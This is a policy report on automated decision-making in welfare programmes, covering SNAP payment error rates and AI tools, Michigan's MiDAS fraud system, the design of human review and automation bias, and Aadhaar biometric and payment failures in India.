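The most worrying result for a benefits office is that a rule for sending answers to human review can flag very few of them even when many are wrong. Yorke applied a rule that would send any answer scoring below 0.99 to a person. Under the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were just 68.7% accurate. Across the eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

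Part of the explanation may be technical. The score came from one position in the model's output. When the model reasoned first, that position could come before its final answer, so the score might have had little to do with the model's confidence in that answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake and believe staff were reviewing every uncertain case when they were seeing almost none.

The percentages don't transfer to benefits. A question about a women's refuge in financial trouble can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare, whereas a payslip usually shows one amount. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4o and might agree more often. But an agency can easily copy the method by running the same past claims several times, under a few sensible setups, and counting how many results change.

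### A target that leaves out wrongful denials

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps more than 37 million Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies, while the federal government has always paid for the benefits. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, set out the scale:

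| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with rates of at least 13.33% get a temporary delay. The US Department of Agriculture announced in June that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026), so the rule will affect most states.

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits paid. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits. The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its rate is 6%, because underpayments don't cancel out overpayments. The calculation ignores small errors, which USDA defines as $58 or less in fiscal year 2026. A family that receives $50 too little every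 month could lose $600 in a year without affecting the rate.

Because the rate leaves out wrongful denials, a state can sometimes lower it by wrongly denying more households. Suppose the state in FRAC's example starts wrongly turning away households with irregular wages, whose cases are the hardest to calculate. Those households would have received $1 million in benefits and accounted for $150,000 of the errors. Without them, the state has $450,000 of errors on $9 million of benefits, a rate of 5%, so it avoids the 5% charge and also spends less on benefits.

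USDA separately measures mistakes in denials by reviewing cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists a national error rate of 43.81% for these cases in fiscal year 2024. A correct refusal with a late or unclear letter also counts as an error, so FRAC (2026) misreads rates above 50% in 14 states as meaning that those states wrongly denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases in fiscal year 2023, when the overall error rate was 44.5%. The share of eligible people who were denied could be higher or lower than 17%, because that figure is a share of denials.

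The separate measure also misses some people. According to FRAC, it counts applicants as properly denied when they cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises a study of about a decade of records from one state, in which 35% of new applications were denied for procedural reasons. Some of those applicants were probably ineligible, but they were denied before anyone determined whether they were.

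Mistakes in denials cost states much less. Bergh and Rosenbaum say states face no penalty for them comparable to the new charge, and in 2018 Congress abolished bonuses that had partly rewarded accurate denials. There is a good case for giving states a financial stake in accuracy, since they make the decisions. A fairer target would count the benefits a state wrongly denied as well as those it wrongly paid.

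The payment error rate is also an unreliable guide to whether a new system works, because it comes from a small sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle cost bands. A state could buy a good system and land in a more expensive band by chance, or credit a useless system for a low error rate that was due to chance.

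### AI and the 6% line

Several states have turned to AI to lower their SNAP error rates. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) says states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems. The table combines Blake's account of the tools, Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates of what each state would owe, and USDA's separate error rate for denials.

| State | AI tool | Payment error rate, 2025 | Estimated cost to state, 2028 | Error rate in denials, including procedure, 2024 |
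|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | In use | 9.89% | $300 million | 49.83% |
| Nevada | In use | 6.22% | $50 million | 30.40% |
| West Virginia | Due to be fully running by early 2027 | 6.69% | $30 million | 40.93% |
| Florida | $4 million approved | 12.97% | $900 million | 54.99% |

In *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*, Stratman says that New York City also uses AI to find mismatched calculations before staff process a case, to lower the error rate.

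Nevada shows how strong the incentive can be. Its estimated charge implies that it pays out about $1 billion in benefits a year, so cutting errors by a little over $2 million would bring it to the 6% line and save it about $50 million. The state spent about $1 million on SAS software that scores cases by risk, so that workers can check the most likely errors first. SAS reported that this helped them identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. The state says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. Independent staff could check for wrongful denials by deciding a sample of the refused cases again.

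In Michigan, by contrast, the $150,000 that MiCARA identified is about 0.02% of the benefits the state pays in three months. Errors caught before approval might otherwise have continued for months, so the tool's effect could be several times larger. That would still be small compared with the 1.9-percentage-point drop in its rate that Michigan needs to reach the next band.

These tools can help claimants when they correct an underpayment or prevent a debt. The danger lies in which errors designers build them to find. The official payment reviews cover only households that receive SNAP, so a model trained on them would have no examples of wrongful denials. It would learn that complicated incomes go with payment errors, and caseworkers under pressure might demand more documents from those families. States could use the same software to check proposed denials for mistakes before sending the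 letters.

SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed in July 2025, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. The law also extended work requirements, and nobody has shown that AI caused any of the fall. But if some of those people wrongly lost their benefits, the payment error rate would not reflect it.

### A sheet of limits

An agency should write down its limits before seeing any test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves. The following sheet is for the agency with a million claims and assumes that a minister has set the cost ratio at nine to one. The other numbers are illustrative, and each agency would have to replace them with its own.

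| Measure | Overall limit | Limit for any group |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people denied | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Denials that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Ineligible people paid | 20% | Publish, no limit |
| Flags that are wrong | 35% | Publish, no limit |
| Eligible people whose payment a flag delays by more than a week | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Claims whose result changes on a rerun or under another reasonable setup | 0.5% | 1% |

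The sheet should give numbers of people as well as percentages, because a minister who signs it ought to see that a limit of 0.1% allows 980 wrongful denials among 980,000 eligible claimants. The 10% limit on the share of denials that are wrong follows from the cost ratio. Above that limit, denying the claims does more harm than paying them all would.

Each group needs its own limit because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 50,000 of the eligible claimants have irregular earnings and the system wrongly flags 10% of them, or 5,000 people. The system could still meet an overall limit of 1% if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.5% of everyone else. The agency can set limits for the groups it used to test its record matching and for others that its data are likely to misrepresent, such as people with irregular earnings.

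The share of flags that are wrong has no group limit because it will differ between groups even when the system treats them alike. With the error rates from the earlier example, 34% of flags are wrong in a group where 2% of claims are ineligible, but 9% are wrong in a group where 10% are ineligible. Forcing the two shares to match would give eligible people in one group a higher chance of being wrongly flagged. The agency should still publish the shares, since a very high one may mean that flags in that group aren't worth acting on.

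Test results come from samples, so the agency should compare each limit with the upper end of the margin of error. If the measured rate is 0.08% but the margin of error extends to 0.3%, the test has not shown that the system meets a limit of 0.1%. The sheet should also name the exact model version, instructions and settings that staff tested, and the agency should test again if any of them change.

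Each limit needs a consequence and a named official who will apply it. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of 6% or lower for payment errors and 1% for errors in denials. The state's payment error rate that year was 16.81%, and its error rate in denials the year before was 53.56%. For an AI system, the sheet should specify that the system will not launch if it misses any limit, and that only the minister can change a limit and must publish the reasons.

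## Giving human reviewers the means to overrule the system

Agencies that automate decisions usually promise that a person will catch the system's mistakes, as Michigan does for food assistance and Nevada for unemployment appeals. Lawmakers also rely on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

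A promise of human review is worth little if the reviewer almost always agrees with the system. Reviewers may agree because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They may also agree because the rules require it, because they have three minutes for each file, or because the file contains only information the system has already used. Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud had human reviewers for some cases, and the state later counted how often they had been wrong.

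### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS followed fixed decision trees that the agency had written. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

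Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of determining. When it found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they didn't reply in time, the software recorded that they had deliberately lied or hidden information to get benefits. Some answers on the form led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

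The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer said she had left her job voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. She didn't answer the questionnaire, and admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. A year later MiDAS found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Other people who didn't answer had moved house. In a 2019 appeal ruling published by vLex, claimants also alleged that MiDAS had reviewed claims going back six years and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

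MiDAS also averaged income, as Robodebt would two years later. According to its records, Khadija Cole earned $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended spreading earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

### Warnings and lawsuits

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped the fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month a federal labour official warned her that an automated system may not make such findings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary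 Judgment*, she replied that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations. The US Department of Labor formally found a breach that November, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled one federal lawsuit in early 2017, agreeing to suspend collection and review its old findings. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency presented the deal as confirming reforms it had already made.

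Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court in 2015. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Three years later it ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automated findings.

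Cahoo and four others sued officials and contractors in federal court, with less success. The trial judge refused to let them represent a wider class. In 2023 an appeals court gave Geskey and Moffet-Massey immunity because the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly made that procedure unlawful. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* notes that claims against two contractors were still pending then.

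### The two error rates

The state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings with and without human involvement:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
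| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure that Blake cites covers only automated findings from an earlier stage of this review, according to the Associated Press (2017). In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud, so the person could still owe the money even though the accusation and the penalty were wrong. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

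The gap between 85% and 44% could mean that the investigators did quite a good job. If they received 100 findings like those the computer made alone, 85 would be wrong. If they then confirmed all 15 correct findings and 12 of the wrong ones, about 44% of the confirmed findings would be wrong, even though they had rejected the other 73 errors. They would have caught most of the errors, but because so few of the computer's findings were right, a large share of the people they accused would still have been wrongly accused.

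It is also possible that the investigators received stronger cases and added little. The agency's results don't settle this because they omit how it chose which cases to refer and how many flags investigators dismissed.

Court records suggest that humans were sometimes involved in name only. An employee opened the files of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, and the computer later moved them from pending to closed within seconds, outside office hours. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings. Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside almost every step, but the decision trees required staff, like the computer, to treat a failure to reply as fraud. Davison hadn't answered her questionnaire, which went to an address she believed she had already left.

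By May 2017, according to an interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. More attentive investigators would not have prevented those errors if they had to apply the same rule. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and an investigator with time to make a phone call might have prevented those.

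### What makes reviewers give in

A heavy caseload is the simplest reason reviewers defer to the system. In the earlier example of a million claims, the system flagged 28,800. If they all arrived in one month and a careful review took half an hour, the agency would need 14,400 hours, or 120 reviewers who each spend 120 hours a month on cases. With only 20 reviewers, each flag would get five minutes. That is barely enough time to read the file, so reviewers would have to trust the system on anything they couldn't check quickly.

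In Telangana, officials deciding on ration cards had to consult Samagra Vedika, the state's record-matching system, before making their own decision. They could accept its answer without explanation but had to give reasons and evidence to reject it, according to the Pulitzer Center, so overruling the system took more work. Suppose an official must finish 100 files in seven hours, and accepting an answer takes two minutes while documenting a disagreement takes 30. The official can overrule the system at most seven times that day. If 15 of its answers are wrong, at least eight will stand, however conscientious the official is.

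The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The evidence comes from an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Telangana defends its system as a curb on corruption, but an official can also take a bribe to refuse someone, or not bother to look at the case. A fairer rule would require a short reason for every decision, whether or not it agrees with the system, and have supervisors check a sample of both kinds.

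In Michigan, CSG recommended a rule similar to Telangana's. An examiner would review the computer's recommendations, which was more cautious than what the agency did, but would need a manager's approval to depart from one. It is unclear from the court's account whether the agency adopted this requirement.

CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. Fear of blame also pushes reviewers toward finding fraud, since auditors are more likely to notice a wrongful payment than a wrongful denial. Political pressure to be tough on fraud contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents.

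Reviewers also tend to accept a result when they can't see the reasons for it. A reviewer who sees only "high risk" has nothing to check, but one who is told that the person owns a car, and is given the registration number, can find out whether that is true. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a guess, saw a language model's answer and could then revise their guess. When the model was wrong, people who also saw its arguments were more accurate than those who saw only its answer. This finding came from an exploratory analysis using GPT-3.5, a very old model, and showing arguments did not improve accuracy overall. A current model can argue much more persuasively for a wrong answer, so reviewers need the underlying record as well as the explanation.

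### Experiments on people who receive advice

Automation bias is less universal than warnings about it suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when professionals did tasks from their own jobs.

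People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice from a decision-support system, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

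*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work, which tested both kinds of mistake on caseworkers. The researchers recruited 125 staff of non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could make the chatbot right 53% of the time for one person and every time for another.

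The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, scored 76%. To isolate the effect of bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 mostly harder questions for which some people had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Suggestion shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Wrong | 19% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers working alone got about 75% of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to about 85%, but a wrong one cut it by roughly two-thirds, so a chatbot would have to be right on more than about 80% of easy questions to help. This threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it suggests that agencies should be more reluctant to give caseworkers AI advice on things they already know.

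The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Even with perfect suggestions, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. They handle many programmes, so government eligibility staff would know these particular rules better. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. An official who can consult the policy manual might catch more of the errors, if the caseload leaves time to read it.

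### Can human oversight work?

Green argues that human-oversight rules assume reviewers can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, but that most cannot. The research he draws on suggests that people do neither reliably. If so, requiring a human reviewer fails to protect people and makes a faulty system look acceptable. It also lets the agency and its supplier blame the junior official who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

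He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Since Green wrote, field trials in child protection have found much better results from people working with algorithms. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for some reports they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal into foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams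 did not investigate more families overall.

The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial could not test this directly because the algorithm could not legally make the decisions.

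Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found similar benefits in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they directed more services and foster care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. An earlier study of child-welfare call screening, summarised by The Talking Machines, used a glitch that had produced some wrong scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

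These results are strong evidence that human review can work, but they don't show that it works for a benefits clerk with a fraud flag. In the Grimon and Mills trial, the social workers had information the algorithm lacked, discussed each case together and were free to ignore the score. MiDAS investigators often had the same wage data as the computer and the same rule for interpreting it. The trials are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

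### What an overrule rate can show

Agencies can easily count how often reviewers overrule the system, but the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose a system recommends 10,000 denials, and consider three possible offices:

| | Wrong recommendations | Overruled | Errors caught | Wrongful denials left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Office B | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Office C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

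Offices A and B both overrule 0.5% of recommendations, but Office A's reviewers make no mistakes, while Office B's miss 95% of the errors. Office C's reviewers overrule far more often, but they pick cases at random, so they catch only a tenth of the errors and overturn 900 correct recommendations. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree, rejecting roughly three suggestions in ten whether the chatbot was good or bad.

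Once an agency knows how often the system is wrong, it can use the overrule rate to calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. This maximum is the overrule rate divided by the error rate. For example, if independent staff re-decide a random sample of cases and find that 10% of the system's recommendations were wrong, an overrule rate of 0.5% means that reviewers caught at most one error in 20.

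Even if reviewers never overrule a system, its error rate remains uncertain. If they overrule none of 1,000 recommendations and would have noticed every mistake, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. If they notice only one mistake in ten, it could be as high as 3%.

### Designing the review

An agency can measure how many mistakes reviewers notice by planting errors in their work. Staff take closed cases with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, and mix them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that the tests exist but not which cases are tests, and the software must block any letter or payment from a test case. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

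The agency can then interpret its overrule rate. If the same reviewers overrule 0.6% of real recommendations and rarely overturn a correct one, the system is probably wrong about 1% of the time, and 0.4% of its recommendations become wrongful denials. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The agency should base them on mistakes it has found in appeals, such as a neighbour's car or a misread payslip, and keep adding new ones.

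Where possible, reviewers should record their own decision before they see the system's. This takes longer, so a busy agency might do it for a random 5% of cases and for all the most serious ones, such as accusations of fraud. The queue has to include some unflagged cases, or reviewers would know that every case they receive had been flagged. If, for example, reviewers refuse 60% of flagged claims before seeing the flag and 95% after, the flag is changing many decisions. The agency can then have experts decide those cases again to find out whether the flag is improving the decisions.

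Reviewers need the original records, including the payslip, the vehicle registration and anything the claimant has sent in. They should also be able to phone the claimant and to depart from a rule that gives an absurd result, or at least hold the decision while someone senior looks at the rule. The agency should time experienced staff to learn how long a proper review takes, then hire enough people or flag fewer cases. It should also count the cases that reach a reviewer because, as Yorke found, a change of setup can leave staff with almost nothing to review.

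The agency should publish overrule rates for each office and type of case, next to the catch rate for planted errors and the share of reviewed decisions later reversed on appeal. It shouldn't set a target for overruling, since reviewers could meet one by overruling decisions at random, as in Office C. Managers also shouldn't treat a reviewer who often disagrees with the system as a problem before rechecking that person's cases. In Michigan, staff complaints about too many fraud findings led the director to switch off the automated ones.

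## Keeping benefits flowing when a check or payment fails

Human review can only help when there is a decision to review. If a scanner at a ration shop rejects someone's fingerprint, the household goes home without grain, even though no official has refused the claim and there is no file to reopen. An agency therefore needs an exception route, an approved way for people to receive a benefit when the normal digital check fails, and something similar for payments that don't arrive.

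### What goes wrong at the shop

Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand, has fingertips worn smooth by age. The Wire reports that the dealer at his village ration shop cleans customers' fingers with sanitiser and tries each one in turn, but fingerprint checks still fail several times a month. Sukra Oram, a woman in her eighties in neighbouring Odisha, had enrolled in Aadhaar before her fingers became too bent to lie flat on a scanner. For the last 16 months of her life, she received neither her rations nor her monthly pension of 1,200 rupees.

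Iris scans help some people with worn fingerprints, but eyes can change too. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported in June that one district had introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration shops, and that anyone who had received a lens implant since enrolling would have to update their Aadhaar record first. Children's fingerprints change as they grow, so UIDAI requires updates at ages five and fifteen. ThePrint's *As UIDAI’s budget falls to a fourth of funds sought* (2026) puts the backlog of biometric updates at about 170 million, which UIDAI plans to clear over five years. The backlog is a problem for families who send a child to the shop because the parents' fingerprints don't work.

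Sometimes a check fails through no fault of the recipient. Researchers from LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, describe in the online journal IDR how a faulty device in one Andhra Pradesh village left nearly 400 people without rations. Local officials had no authority to override it, and getting help from the state's IT staff took months. Records can also be wrongly linked. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a Jharkhand farmer who found that his Aadhaar number was attached to his wife's ration card. The dealer turned him away because her name appeared on the card twice.

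The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure, which the claimant often can't find out. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) found that 92% of failures were labelled "biometric mismatch". That label covers both dirty scanners and worn fingers, so the claimant doesn't know whether to wash their hands or travel to an Aadhaar centre. An update costs 100 rupees, or 700 if staff bring the equipment to the person's home. India's national auditor recommended that UIDAI reconsider charging people who weren't at fault, but The Wire found that UIDAI still charged them.

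### How often checks fail

The Indian government publishes no count of people who go without a benefit because a check failed. In August 2025, a member of parliament asked whether it had surveyed the problem. The reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025), lists causes and alternative checks but cites no survey. UIDAI could not produce the figure from its own logs because it keeps no record of what each check was for, according to *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (Ministry of Electronics & IT, 2026). The food department knows what its checks are for, but it said in an earlier answer from the same ministry that it had no data on failed checks and would have to ask the states.

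The most recent official figures concern take-home food for young children, pregnant women and new mothers. In June 2026, 932,322 of 43.7 million eligible recipients (2.1%) had not passed the required identity and face checks, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The ministry responsible did not say how many of them went without food. It says each person needs to pass only once, so some may not have tried yet. The share was 9.1% in Kerala and less than 0.1% in Karnataka, probably more because of differences in local administration than differences in people's faces.

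Older figures cover ration shops more directly, but they count different things. UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in 2018 that 12% of checks for government services failed, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. Singh and Chhatre counted ration cards in Andhra Pradesh and did the same in *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (2018) and *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Haryana* (2019). For *State of Aadhaar* (2019), Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues asked people what had happened on their last visit to the ration shop. They ran a short national survey of 147,868 people and a longer one of 19,209.

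| Where and when | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, 1–16 December 2017 | Ration cards that failed the check | 2.5% |
| Delhi, March 2018 | Ration cards that failed the check | 1.3% |
| Haryana, November 2018 | Ration cards that failed the check | 0.5% |
| India, 2019 | Ration users who failed at their last attempt | 4.7% |
| India, 2019 | Ration users who failed and got no food at that attempt | 1.5% |

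The last two rows show that a failed check does not always mean a month without food. About two-thirds of the people who failed got their rations anyway, and some of the others may have succeeded on a later visit. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports that in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of benefit recipients passed on the first try, but about 96% passed within four. The failure rate there was therefore above 75% on first attempts but only about 4% for people given up to four. Neither rate reflects the burden of returning, and 70% of those denied rations over a failed check had to return the next day.

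Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* says 20.3 million checks fail every month, 6.5% of the total, and describes these as people denied access. This figure should be treated with caution. The article gives no source for the monthly total, which is about a ninth of what its own daily figure would give.

Other problems can exclude more people than Aadhaar does. In the 2019 survey, 0.5% of pensioners had missed their last payment because of Aadhaar, while 5.7% had missed it for other known reasons, which a better scanner would not have fixed.

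### Who fails again and again

Suppose 2% of a programme's recipients fail the check each month. If failures were independent from month to month, a recipient's chance of failing at least once in a year would be 21.5% (1 − 0.98^12).

Real failures recur for the same people, because a finger that is worn in March is still worn in April. If 4,000 of 100,000 recipients have poor fingerprints and fail the check in 40% of months, and the rest fail about once in 240 months, the overall monthly failure rate is still 2%.

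| Over one year | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| People with at least one | 21,500 | 8,700 |
| People with three or more | 150 | 3,700 |

When failures cluster, fewer people fail, but many of them fail repeatedly. Singh and Chhatre found some evidence of this in Andhra Pradesh, where 5,264 (5.6%) of the 94,030 cards that failed in December 2017 had also failed in November. If failures were independent, an overlap that large would require about 5.6% of all cards to have failed in November, more than twice December's rate. Most of the cards that failed in December had not failed the month before, so an agency has to plan for both new and repeated failures. After a second failure, it could give the person a permanent alternative to fingerprint checks so that they don't have to show every month that their fingerprints don't work.

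### The disputed deaths in Jharkhand

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in 2017 after her family lost its rations because of an Aadhaar problem. Her family said she had starved, and The India Forum also describes her death as starvation. Officials said she had died of malaria.

Etwariya Devi, a 67-year-old widow in the same state, died on 25 December that year. Dutta and Kumar (2018), in *Another aadhaar-related starvation death in Jharkhand village*, say that her household had received no rations since October and that she had missed two months of her pension. They attribute her death to hunger and exhaustion, and report that she lost her rations because a fingerprint check failed. The Right to Food Campaign, an Indian network of activists, has documented more than 20 starvation deaths in which it says Aadhaar problems blocked access to rations.

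These accounts don't show how many people would have lived if the checks had worked. The families were already very poor, and Devi's sometimes ate only rice and salt all day. Campaigners also looked for deaths that followed a loss of rations, so their list has no comparison group. But a diagnosis of malaria doesn't rule out hunger as a cause, because malnutrition makes infections more dangerous. An agency can more easily determine whether a household missed its grain, and it should investigate that from its own records without waiting for agreement on the cause of death.

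### Older people without an identity card in Uganda

Uganda's Senior Citizens' Grant is a small monthly payment, mostly to people over 80, and claimants needed a national identity card or number to receive it. Researchers at New York University and two Ugandan organisations reported in 2021 that up to a third of the country's adults had no card. Some older people could not travel to register. Others had cards with the wrong date of birth, which made them appear too young for the grant.

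A spare scanner or a phone code would not have helped them, since both depend on a correct entry in the register. They needed another way to prove their age, such as a baptism record or the word of a local leader who had known them for decades. An exception route has to cover people who never got into the system as well as those it fails to recognise.

### Payments that don't arrive

In an Aadhaar-based payment, the agency supplies a person's Aadhaar number instead of a bank account number. A national payments company looks up which bank the number is linked to, and that bank credits the account. The payment fails if there is no link or the account has closed. The money can also go to an account the person has forgotten or never knew about.

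In 2017, the Indian phone company Airtel opened bank accounts for customers who thought they were only verifying their SIM cards. Each new account became the one linked to the customer's Aadhaar number, so the government paid its cooking-gas subsidies into that account. Airtel later agreed to return about 1.9 billion rupees. The payment system would have recorded all those transfers as successful.

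Bhardwaj and Chhatre (2019), in *Analysis of failures in Aadhaar enabled Payment System*, found that 40% of first-time transactions failed, mostly because the customer's Aadhaar number was not linked to a bank account or phone. They studied transactions by bank customers, not government wage payments, but wage payments depend on the same link.

India's rural jobs programme pays wages only after someone has uploaded the attendance record and the system has closed it, so an error at any stage delays the money. LibTech's researchers met a worker in Andhra Pradesh who had not completed the Aadhaar payment requirements. The programme deleted his job card and listed him as dead, although he was still collecting his rations in person every month. To fix a rejected payment, a worker may have to correct the Aadhaar record, then the bank link and then the job card, at separate offices.

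An agency can avoid much of this by recording separately whether a payment was sent and whether the person received it. If a bank returns a payment, staff should contact the person within a few days and offer cash or another account, keeping the money in that person's name in the meantime. When the linked account changes, the agency should ask the person to confirm it before sending money there. It can find forgotten accounts by phoning a random sample of recipients each month to ask whether they got the money.

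### Outages

In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out hundreds of online public services, including digital identity and post office banking. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later 709. The fire also destroyed a file storage system for civil servants, which had no outside backup. South Korea's digital government is among the most advanced in the world, so other countries should expect outages too.

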